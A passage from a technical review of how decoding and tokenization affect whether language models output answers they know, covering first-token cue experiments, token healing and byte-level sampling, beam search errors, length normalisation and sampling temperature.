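They also counted how many right answers in each dataset begin with the same token. When the right first token was not among the model's candidates, supplying it beat the best candidate by about 8 points if it began only one answer, and by 10 to 16 points if 2 to 20 answers shared it. If the cue worked by identifying the answer, the tokens that begin only one answer should have helped most.

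This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the token alone identifies the answer. But the model also has the question, and the two together may be enough. Five answers in the dataset may begin with "Par", but probably only one is an Olympic host city. Tokens shared by more than 20 answers gave almost no advantage (0.6 and 1.6 points), as expected if the information in the cue matters.

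Another reply is that the models could often find these answers without a cue. Sok and colleagues had each Llama model reason in writing 16 times per question and checked whether any attempt was right. The 8B model was right at least once on 77% of the questions where the cue corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%.

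So the cue often brings out answers that the model can reach by itself. The overlap is not conclusive evidence of this, because a hint and 16 attempts both help most with easier questions, and one lucky guess in 16 is enough to count. For the 70B model, 38% of the errors that the cue corrected stayed wrong in all 16 attempts.

### A right start against a matched wrong one

Another experiment, the crossed-cue control, tests the objection more directly. Sok and colleagues paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two places, and whose correct first tokens were not among the model's candidates. They gave the model each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. For example, a question about the 1900 Olympics might appear once with the start of "Paris" and once with the start of "London". Each token was therefore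 correct for one question in the pair and wrong for the other.

They compared cases where the model had given the two starts similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7. If the cue only hinted at how the answer begins, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence, measured by the average entropy of the tokens that followed.

| Model | More confident after the right start | Accuracy with no cue | Accuracy choosing the more confident start | Accuracy with the right start |
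|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

All four models continued the right start more confidently than chance would predict. But they readily followed either start. Llama-3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of the questions after the right start and 78% after the wrong one.

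The preference is also modest. Suppose a model always favoured the right start on questions where it had the relevant information, and favoured it half the time on the rest. Then 60% to 67% would mean that it had the information on 20% to 33% of these questions.

The model's preference for the right starts owes little to the wrong starts being a poor fit for the question. The right start always leads to at least one fitting answer, while few or no answers of the right kind may begin with its partner's start, and that alone could make the model less confident. Sok and colleagues checked this in Llama-3.1 8B by counting the pairs in which the combined confidence favoured the right starts. The share fell only from 72.2% to 68.8% with narrower answer types, such as cities instead of places, and was 70.9% when both wrong starts had led to answers of the right kind.

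It is harder for a model to choose the right start over its own first choice than over other wrong starts. On questions where Llama-3.1 8B's first character was wrong, the model was more confident in the continuation of the right character than in that of the typical alternative 82.7% of the time, but more confident than in the continuation of its own choice only 39.9% of the time. This is why searching over possible starts without knowing the answer gained little.

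### Weaker cues in other scripts

The cue also improved every model in all seven languages of MKQA, a multilingual question set, but it usually helped less outside the Latin alphabet. Qwen2.5 72B gained 18.3 points in English, 17.5 in Spanish, 8.5 in Korean and 3.7 in Russian.

Sok and colleagues attribute these losses mainly to tokenization. With Qwen's tokenizer, the first token was a single character for 47% of the English answers and 88% of the Russian ones. One Cyrillic letter reveals little about a name. Korean may have gained more than Russian because a single Korean character reveals more, even though slightly more of the Korean answers began with a single-character token.

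The same pattern appeared within English, where longer first tokens brought larger gains. Sok and colleagues accept that at least part of the effect therefore comes from what the cue reveals about the answer. The number of errors corrected by supplying the first token is best treated as an upper limit on how many answers the model knew but failed to begin, at least among errors that a correct first token can fix.

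### Is W or the hidden state responsible?

The cue changes the hidden state that $W$ is applied to, but not $W$ itself. When the model completes "Charles" with "Darwin", we learn that $W$ can produce the right token from this new state, but not what the state after "A:" contained.

The cue "Charles" would work in either of two cases. That earlier state may have encoded the author in a direction nearly orthogonal to the unembedding row for "Charles". Or it may not have determined the author at all, and the word "Charles" let the earlier layers retrieve the rest.

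Surface-form competition involves the output layer, but it needn't mean that $W$ has learned bad values. Each opening has its own row in $W$, so the hidden state must either divide the probability among equivalent openings or favour one. In large assistants it usually favours one. The remaining wrong first tokens occur when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one, and the error could come from either $W$ or the earlier layers.

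The late appearance of first tokens suggests that the problem lies more in the earlier layers than in the output layer. The tuned lens, which uses the model's own $W$, can often detect the third token of an answer before the middle of the network, so $W$ can decode at least some early states. But the lens is trained to match the model's usual predictions, so it could miss an answer stored in an unusual format. Gupta and colleagues' clearest results are also for answers that the models got right.

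Yeom and colleagues conclude that assistant training changes the mapping from hidden state to output more than it changes the information in the hidden state. On multiple-choice questions, probes on the final hidden state predicted whether the answer would be right slightly better in assistant versions than in base versions, with an average AUC difference of 0.08. The difference was 0.29 when the prediction used the probability of the correct option instead of a probe.

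But the two measures aren't comparable. The probe predicts success without being given the right option, while the second measure uses the answer key to look up that option's probability. Base models may also score badly on the second measure because they often begin with a line break. Assistant training changes the hidden states and can change $W$ too. To separate these effects, one would have to swap $W$ between the base and assistant versions, as He and colleagues did between training checkpoints.

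## How does the way text is cut into tokens change which answers come out?

An answer's first token depends partly on the tokenizer. A name may be one token in one model and four in another, and a space at the end of a question changes which tokens the model would normally write next.

### One string, many token sequences

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in two steps. The tokenizer first splits text into chunks, usually just before each space, so most English tokens start with a space. It then breaks each chunk into single bytes (letters, in English) and joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. The same text always produces the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. But the vocabulary also contains the smaller pieces, so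 other sequences of tokens spell the same string. Llama 2's tokenizer always cuts "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 ways to build the word from its vocabulary. Training text goes through the same tokenizer, so a model normally learns from only one of the 52.

### When a prompt stops inside a token

Suppose someone types "Hello wor" and wants the model to finish the second word. The tokenizer splits this into "Hello" and " wor", so the model has to continue with "ld". Hayase and colleagues found that OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gives "ld" a probability of about 0.05%. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 3%, so typing three correct letters makes the rest of the word about 60 times less likely than the whole word was.

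This happens because the tokenizer always encodes " world" as a single token. In the training text, the token " wor" appeared only at the start of other words, so the model learned not to continue it with "ld".

Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, show that even a perfectly trained model would have this problem. In their example, text consists only of the letters A and B, and an A follows another A with probability $1-\alpha$. The vocabulary is "A", "B" and "AA". Since the tokenizer merges two adjacent As into "AA", another A never follows the token "A". Given the prompt "A", the perfect model therefore gives a second A a probability of zero instead of $1-\alpha$.

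A probe on the hidden state after " wor" might well identify "world" as the intended word. It would then look as if the output layer had lost the answer, although $W$ would be giving the probabilities that the training data support.

A space at the end of a prompt has the same effect. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2 the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned " one" a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" was 0.0000005, and greedy decoding continued with "ills of the world are seen".

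The question about *The Origin of Species* could go wrong in this way too. If the prompt ends with "A:", the answer usually starts with the token " Charles", which includes the space. If the prompt ends with "A: ", the space is already a separate token, and the model has to produce "Charles" without one. In training, a name after a colon would almost always have shared a token with the space before it, so the right answer may become much less likely.

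### Token healing and exact conversion

Token healing is a simple remedy. The software tokenizes the prompt, removes the last token, and has the model choose a new token that begins with the removed text. Generation then continues as usual. In the proverb, this removes the final space, and the most probable token that starts with a space is " one".

Removing one token isn't always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l", but after " wor" the most probable token starting with "l" is "l" itself, so the text doesn't change. To produce " world", the software would have to remove two tokens.

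An exact solution considers every token sequence that could have produced the typed text. Vieira and colleagues call this set the covering of a string $s$. It contains the sequences whose text begins with $s$ and whose last token is the one that reaches the end of $s$ or runs past it. If $C(s)$ is the covering, the probability that the next character is $c$ is

$$P(c \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C(sc)} P(t)}{\sum_{t \in C(s)} P(t)}$$

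where $sc$ is the string with $c$ added.

Consider the prompt "Hello wor". The real probability of " world" after "Hello" is 0.03. Suppose the only other tokens that begin with the same letters are " worth", at 0.001, and " wor", at 0.0001. The next letter is then "l" with a probability of at least 0.03/0.0311, or 96%. The token " wor" has only 0.3% of the three tokens' total probability, but an ordinary prompt forces the model to continue from it.

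The covering can be very large. For "Hello, worl" it contains 36,608 sequences in GPT-2, although the one ending in " world" has 98.2% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable sequences as they work through the string. Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, discards every sequence that the tokenizer itself would not produce, which it can check two neighbouring tokens at a time. The remaining sequences differ only near the end of the prompt. In a test on 100-character passages, ByteSampler processed an average of 0.72 more tokens than ordinary prompting.

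Hayase and colleagues also cut English documents at random points and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. It was right 29.5% of the time with ordinary prompting, 71.6% with token healing and 81.6% with ByteSampler. Token healing reached 76.3% when it went back two tokens instead of one, but 75.4% when it went back four. People rarely stop typing at random points, so these numbers don't measure how often real prompts have this problem.

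### Chinese, German and code

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, looked for prompts that end inside a token even though the user has finished a word. They found them in three kinds of text:

- Chinese has no spaces between words, so one token can cover several. The words for "is" and "a" often form a single token, and a prompt that ends after "is" stops in the middle of it. Depending on the tokenizer, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token.
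- German joins words into compounds. *Eigelb* (egg yolk) consists of *Ei* and *gelb*, but a tokenizer may cut it into "E", "igel" and "b". The rate for German was 3% to 8% with five tokenizers and about 37% with two others.
- In code, tokenizers merge punctuation marks, such as a closing bracket and a colon. More than half of the boundaries after punctuation fell inside a token with every tokenizer except Gemma's, where the rate was 16% to 33%.

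Xu and colleagues measured the damage by asking models to repeat a given text and supplying the start of the repetition, up to one of these boundaries. For comparison, they cut the same prompts back to the previous token boundary. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly.

| Text | Prompt ends inside a token | Prompt cut back | Token healing | ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
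| German | 16.4% | 89.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Code | 5.1% | 88.5% | 94.1% | 100% |

Across all the models tested, accuracy was 61 to 96 percentage points lower when the prompt ended inside a token. In Qwen3-32B, the probability of the correct next token was typically about 1,800 times lower in Chinese and 740 times lower in German, assuming the paper reports natural logarithms. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns better.

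Some of the errors would be harmless outside a repetition task. In one Chinese example, the model skipped the word for "a" and wrote "island chain", which still makes sense. But the problem also occurs in translation. When Qwen3-32B continued a translation from English to Chinese, it matched the reference translation 16.0% of the time if the existing text ended inside a token and 51.0% if it ended at a token boundary.

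All of these prompts were chosen because they end inside a token. Xu and colleagues point out that the problem has little effect on English text or in chat applications. English tokens rarely extend across a space, and chat formats put special tokens between the user's message and the reply, so the answer always starts at a token boundary. The problem therefore explains little about why a chatbot gets a factual question wrong. It matters more for code completion, for base models that continue raw text, and for replies that a user or researcher has already begun. For example, if a reply has been started with "Char", the model may be unlikely to continue with "les".

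### When a scorer reads the wrong token

Tokenization can also make a model seem to know less than its written answers would show. Many evaluations compare the probabilities of certain tokens instead of having the model write an answer, so the result depends on which tokens they compare.

Suppose a model has to name the host city of the 1900 Olympics after "A:", and its first-token probabilities include these invented values.

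| City | With a leading space | Without a space | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| London | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Scoring only the tokens without a leading space would favor London three to one. Greedy decoding would output " Paris", and Paris also has the higher probability when the forms with and without a space are summed. A chat reply usually starts with the form without a space, so no single choice is right for every prompt.

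*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions with 15 models. In one version, the prompt ended with "Answer: " and the scorer read the answer letters without a leading space. In the other, the prompt ended with "Answer:" and the scorer read the letters with a leading space. On MMLU, the second version raised accuracy for every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. It also changed the top model. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% in the first version, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% in the second.

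The largest difference was on TruthfulQA, where Qwen 2.5 72B scored 63.3% in one version and 75.0% in the other. (The paper's text attributes this gain to HellaSwag, but its full results list it under TruthfulQA.) For Qwen 2.5 7B the difference was only 2.5 points. Studies that compare a probe with a model's option letters could therefore overstate the probe-generation gap if they read the wrong letter tokens, though usually not by much. The choice also mattered less when the model reasoned before answering. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 69.6% and 70.1% on MMLU, which was not a statistically significant difference.

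Scoring only the beginning of an answer can cause a much larger error. Xu and colleagues found that after " natural language", Llama 3.2 1B gave " processing" a probability of 0.788 but " processin" only 0.0000135. Any text that begins with the longer string also begins with the shorter one, so the shorter string should be at least as likely. The second number is too low because it covers only the token sequence for " processin" and leaves out the single token " processing". Likewise, looking up the probability of the tokens for "Char" doesn't show how likely the answer is to begin with those letters.

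### How much probability do other tokenizations hold?

A scorer that uses the right form of a word can still miss some of its probability, because the model may produce the word from different tokens. For the word " tongueless" in Gemma, Geh and colleagues found that the canonical tokenization, " tong", "uel" and "ess", had 47.4% of the word's probability, while " tongue" and "less" had 51.8%.

Suppose " tongueless" has a total probability of 0.30 in some context, and a rival answer has 0.20, all of it on its canonical tokens. Scoring only the canonical tokens gives " tongueless" 0.474 × 0.30 = 0.142 and ranks it second. Adding up all its tokenizations puts it first. The underestimate can be far larger. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization had only 0.04% of the probability.

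These are exceptions, though. Geh and colleagues proved that computing the exact sum is intractable in general, so they estimated it by sampling tokenizations. The estimate was not meaningfully higher than the canonical probability in any of the cases they examined. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* that leaving out the other tokenizations usually changes a text's log-likelihood by no more than 0.5%, although the difference is larger for text with long, complex words.

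Vieira and colleagues found a larger effect. With Llama 3.1 8B, including other tokenizations reduced the average information per byte of Wikipedia text from 0.66 to 0.53 bits, so the text became considerably more probable. But they measured this on only 4,000 bytes, and the corpus puts spaces around punctuation marks, which may make its canonical tokenization unusually unlikely.

Geh and colleagues also tested whether adding up probabilities across tokenizations helps models answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 33.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 16.6% to 22.3% for Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer model. On HellaSwag, Mamba's accuracy fell from 32.4% to 31.6%.

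The gains came from rough estimates based on a limited number of samples, with the number tuned on separate questions. As the number of samples grew, the estimates approached the canonical probabilities and the advantage disappeared, so the gains don't show that canonical scoring had missed much of the right answers' probability. Different wordings of an answer, such as "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin", therefore probably divide its probability much more than different tokenizations of the same wording do.

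### Names that share a fragment

Tokenization can change the answer that greedy decoding produces even when every complete answer keeps the same probability. Suppose a model's answers to a question about a biologist are "Darwin" (0.35), "Wallace" (0.25), "Whewell" (0.20) and "Weismann" (0.20). If each name is a single token, greedy decoding outputs "Darwin". If the tokenizer splits the other three names after the "W", greedy decoding picks "W" first, because its probability is 0.65. The most likely continuation is "allace", so the answer is "Wallace", even though "Darwin" is still the most probable name.

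Sampling would produce "Darwin" 35% of the time with either tokenizer. Converting token probabilities exactly into character probabilities wouldn't help greedy decoding here, because "W" would also be the most probable first letter.

It is hard to tell how often this causes factual errors. Most of the evidence concerns words split in the question, not the answer. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) scored how badly four models' tokenizers split the words in each question, giving a higher score to fragments the model found improbable in context. On a set of geography questions, three of the four models had significantly worse splitting in the questions they got wrong. But tokenizers split rare place names more, and models probably know less about rare places. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation and call poor tokenization a "weak cause" of errors.

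A stronger test keeps the question and the model fixed and changes only the tokenization. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) did this for arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Grouping them from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, which matches how people write thousands and millions. This change raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. Since $W$ stayed the same, the model must have been capable of many answers that the usual grouping prevented. But the task was calculation, so the result is only weak evidence about recalling a number such as a year or a population.

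Evidence about dates has the same limitation. Tokenizers split a string such as "10271606" differently, and *Date Fragments* (2025) uses these differences to compare models. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether models that split dates into more pieces do worse at date arithmetic. The correlation between splitting and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. The paper concludes that splitting is a major obstacle in languages with little training data. For English, it cites earlier work showing that models can put the pieces of a date back together.

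For names, a familiar spelling seems to matter more than the number of pieces. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models can match names written in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi, with the same names in Latin letters. Names split into more pieces benefited more from being written in Latin letters, but the relationship was weak. Automatic conversion to Latin letters reduced the number of pieces but lowered performance in most cases, while the Latin spellings that people actually use improved it. Two models that split Devanagari names about half as much as a third model had similar difficulties to it.

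A direct test for factual answers would compare two models trained on the same text with tokenizers that differ only in how they split the answer names. If one model wrote "Wallace" where the other wrote "Darwin", and both gave the complete names similar probabilities, the tokenizer would have caused the difference.

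## Which answers do greedy decoding and beam search miss?

Greedy decoding commits to each token before the model has computed what could follow it, so it can miss the most probable answer no matter how the tokenizer splits the text.

### How beam search finds an answer that greedy decoding misses

Suppose a model has to name a naturalist. Its first token is "John" with probability 0.5 or "Charles" with probability 0.4. Several naturalists were called John, so even the most likely surname, "Gould", follows "John" with a probability of only 0.3. "Darwin" follows "Charles" with a probability of 0.9.

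$$P(\text{John Gould}) = 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15, \qquad P(\text{Charles Darwin}) = 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

Greedy decoding outputs "John Gould", although "Charles Darwin" is more than twice as probable. This is a search error. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors from model errors, in which the model gives the worse text the higher probability.

Beam search makes fewer search errors because it extends up to k partial texts at once. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, describe the steps:

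1. Start with an empty text whose score is zero.
2. Extend each unfinished text with every token in the vocabulary, adding the token's log-probability to the score. Leave finished texts as they are.
3. Keep the k texts with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text with the highest score ends with the end token, then return it.

With k = 2, beam search keeps "John" and "Charles" in the first round, then "Charles Darwin" (0.36) and "John Gould" (0.15) in the second. If the end token is nearly certain after both names, the search returns "Charles Darwin". Beam search with k = 1 is greedy decoding.

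A beam can still discard the start of the most probable text, but only if that text is fairly improbable. The start of a text is always at least as probable as the whole. A beam of width k discards it only if k other beginnings are each at least as probable, and all k + 1 probabilities can't add up to more than one. The beam therefore always finds the most probable text if that text's probability is above 1/(k + 1), which is 50% for greedy decoding, 33% for a beam of two and about 9% for a beam of ten. A short factual answer can easily exceed 9%, but a particular wording of a long paragraph almost never does.

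### When the most probable text is empty

To count search errors, Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search, which always finds the most probable text. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search abandons a partial text once it is less probable than the best finished text found so far. They applied it to a transformer that translated 2,169 sentences from English to German. A higher BLEU score means the translations match human ones more closely.

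| Search | Search errors | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0.0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The most probable output for more than half of the sentences was empty, containing only the end token. Greedy decoding and beam search produced reasonable translations only because they failed to find this empty output. A beam of 100 made slightly fewer search errors than a beam of ten, but large beams lowered BLEU because their translations were too short. With a larger and better model, the most probable output was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

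The empty output has an advantage because its probability is that of a single end token, while the probability of a longer output is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If every token of a translation has a probability of 80%, a 20-token translation has a probability of 1.2% and a 40-token translation has a probability of 0.013%. If the end token has a probability of 2% at the start, the empty output is more probable than either. In the experiment, the most probable output was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

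### What length normalisation changes

The usual correction divides a text's log-probability by a power of its length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1. When $\alpha$ is 1, the score is the average log-probability per token.

This can also favour the wrong answer. Suppose "Darwin" is one token with a probability of 0.5, while "Alfred" has a probability of 0.2 and "Russel" and "Wallace" are practically certain to follow.

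| Answer | Probability | Log-probability | Score, α = 0.6 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Alfred Russel Wallace | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.83 | −0.54 |

With $\alpha$ = 1, the wrong answer scores higher, although it is less than half as probable. Its last two tokens add no information about who wrote the book, but they triple the divisor. A rare name that the tokenizer splits into many predictable fragments would benefit in the same way.

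Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalisation on the 48.3% of sentences for which the slower searches finished in time. It raised the BLEU of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, but a beam of ten without normalisation reached 37.0. Exact search also reached 37.0 when they fixed its output to the same length as the beam's, so the beam's search errors made no difference to BLEU when length was held constant.

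### A most probable text can still be rare

The most probable output of a distribution, called its mode, can be very unlike the outputs the distribution usually produces. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with repeated draws in which one outcome has a probability of 0.8. The most probable sequence of 100 draws consists entirely of that outcome, but its probability is only about two in ten billion. Nearly all sequences drawn at random contain the outcome about 80 times.

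Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that empty translations are more the fault of searching for the most probable translation than of the model. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for German, Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English. For up to a third of the sentences, at least one of the 1,000 translations was empty, but those sentences averaged only 1.2 empty translations each. The lengths of the random translations also matched human translations better than the lengths of beam search outputs, which were usually too short.

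The output of beam search could also be rare. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, it appeared among the 1,000 random translations for only 4.8% to 8.4% of test sentences. For German, it appeared for 44.3% to 49.3%.

Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws several texts at random and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty text scores poorly because it resembles none of them. Aiming for the mode, as beam search does, did most harm where the models were most uncertain. With 30 random texts per sentence, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala on average (26.0 against 24.3 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations). It scored lower for German (34.4 against 37.1).

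When a question has one short answer, however, the mode can hold much of the probability. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find LLaMA-7B's mode for each of 1,000 instructions, and it was empty for 70.7% of them. Most of the instructions with a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7% of the instructions.

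Yoshida and colleagues explain this with a small amount of noise in the training data. Suppose there are N equally good outputs, but a share $\varepsilon$ of training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/10$, so its mode is bad when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}$$

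If a short sentence has 20 good translations, more than a third of the examples would have to be bad for the empty output to be the most likely one. For a scientific abstract that could be written in $2^{100}$ ways, a share of about $8 \times 10^{-30}$ is enough. By the same formula, a question with only one right answer would need more than 91% bad examples. Empty modes are therefore a serious problem for essays but much less of a problem for questions such as who wrote *The Origin of Species*.

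### Wider beams on recent models

More recent studies have tested ordinary beam search on reasoning problems, mostly with poor results. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of R1 and QwQ-32B fell sharply with beams wider than two, and that GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B gained nothing from wider beams.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) tested whether the search or the score was responsible. When the beam ranked texts by the model's own perplexity, widening it from one to four barely changed a Qwen model's accuracy, but lowered a Llama model's by 5.4 percentage points and a Mistral model's by 3.9. When the scores came from a process reward model, a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. Beam search could reach better solutions,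 but ranking by the models' own probabilities didn't select them. The paper attributes the losses to noise in the scores. With more candidates to compare, the top-ranked one is more likely to have a score that is too high by chance.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested more directly whether probable answers tend to be correct, using Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. When they compared answers to different questions, the more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. But among 32 responses to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The correlation tended to be higher for questions that the model usually got right. A decoder chooses among responses to one question, so finding a more probable response is not a reliable way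 to find a correct one. Their beam search results provide little evidence about wide beams, because they used a beam width of at most three and normalised for length.

Wide beams did help with geometry problems. *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) found that more than 85% of Qwen3-VL-8B's candidates included step-by-step reasoning with a beam of 40. Random sampling produced less varied answers, and its mix of solution types stayed almost the same regardless of the number of candidates. But the comparison evaluated the top k candidates together, and a user would still need a way to choose the right one.

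### Branching over the first token

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) took the ten most probable first tokens, continued greedily from each, and chose the reply with the highest confidence in its final answer. They measured confidence as the average of $p_1 - p_2$ over the final answer's tokens, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest token probabilities at each position.

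For example, they asked PaLM-2 Large, a base model from Google, whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. Greedy decoding produced the wrong answer, an odd year, with a confidence of 0.117. Starting from the fourth most probable first token produced the correct answer, "1964, an even year", with a confidence of 0.949.

The table compares ways of choosing among the ten replies. The tests are 100 school math problems from GSM8K and the same question about celebrities' birth years, which guessing would get right half the time.

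| Chosen reply | GSM8K | Even or odd year |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44% | 57% |
| Most probable of ten | 37% | 55% |
| Most probable after length normalisation | 51% | 57% |
| Most confident final answer | 72% | 95% |

Choosing the most probable of the ten replies lowered accuracy, so search errors can't explain the greedy failures. Short replies tend to have higher total probability, and they usually gave an answer without any working. With Mistral-7B, beam search with a beam width of ten scored 6.7% on GSM8K, compared with 9.9% for greedy decoding and 25.1% for Wang and Zhou's method.

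The gains also don't show that the hidden state after "A:" contained the right answer. Once "1964" is in the text, the model can use it to work out that the year is even. The earlier state may have held the birth year but not the answer to the question.

A prompt that asks for reasoning can have the same effect without any branching. It raised PaLM-2 Large's greedy accuracy on the whole GSM8K test from 34.8% to 75.1%, while branching alone reached 63.2%. Branching raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy by 15.2 points before instruction training but by only 7.0 points after it. Models that already reason in writing before they answer probably gain even less from branching.

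Reasoning also helps with plain factual questions. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on 500 TriviaQA questions from 75.6% to 81.2%. As with the birth years, the extra text changes the hidden states from which the model answers, so the gain doesn't measure search errors.

### Did the search miss the answer, or was it improbable?

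We can tell whether a wrong answer comes from the search or from the model's probabilities by comparing the probability of the complete right answer with that of the answer the model wrote. If the right answer is more probable, the search missed it. If it is less probable, even a perfect search would not have returned it, so the probabilities are the cause.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the probability of each model's greedy answer with that of the reference solution on a single puzzle. The greedy answer was more probable for every model tested. This is very little evidence, especially since GPT-4o-mini's greedy answer was correct, so greedy decoding hadn't missed the correct answer in that case.

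Beam search can also show a model's candidate answers. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) used beams of ten to measure models' uncertainty about short answers. When asked who plays Charlie in the *Santa Clause* films, Gemma 3 4B gave the highest probability, 0.318, to "Tim Allen", who plays Charlie's father. The search also found the right answer, "Eric Lloyd", but it came tenth because the model gave it a probability of only 0.004.

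Beam search doesn't correct surface-form competition either. In another of their examples, the beam contained "sixth" (0.314), "6" (0.169), "6th" (0.104) and "six" (0.023). Their combined probability is 0.61, but a rival answer with a single form and a probability of 0.35 would rank first.

Gemma was tested on 2,000 TriviaQA questions using beam search with ten texts in the beam. For 22.7% of the questions, those ten texts had a combined probability above 84%, so any answer outside the beam must have a probability below 16%. The share of such questions rose to between 30% and 40% for the shortest answers.

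No recent study appears to have compared the accuracy of greedy decoding and beam search on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. The closest comparison, in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), used questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL 3B got a slightly higher average score with greedy decoding than with beam search (3.64 against 3.54), and 34% of its answers contained hallucinations with either method.

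The first-token measurements by Yeom and colleagues give some idea of how often search errors could occur. In their typical case for Llama-3.1-70B, the wrong first token was 1.45 times as probable as all the right openings combined. The right answer could then be more probable as a whole only if the rest of the model's answer had a probability below 1/1.45, or 69%, given that first token. This could happen when many names share the token, as with "John", but it is unlikely when the token already identifies one person.

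## Which answers does sampling recover, and which does truncation remove?

Sampling can produce the right answer even when a wrong one is more probable, because each answer appears about as often as its probability implies. But most systems change the probabilities before sampling, and some of these changes make unlikely answers impossible.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax:

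$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u/T}} = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) puts the usual default settings between 0.6 and 1.0.

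Truncation keeps a set $A$ of tokens, gives all others a probability of zero, and rescales the rest:

$$P_A(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} P(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A$$

If $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the tokens in order of probability, top-k keeps the first $k$ of them. Top-p keeps the first $m$, where $m$ is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(v_i) \ge p$$

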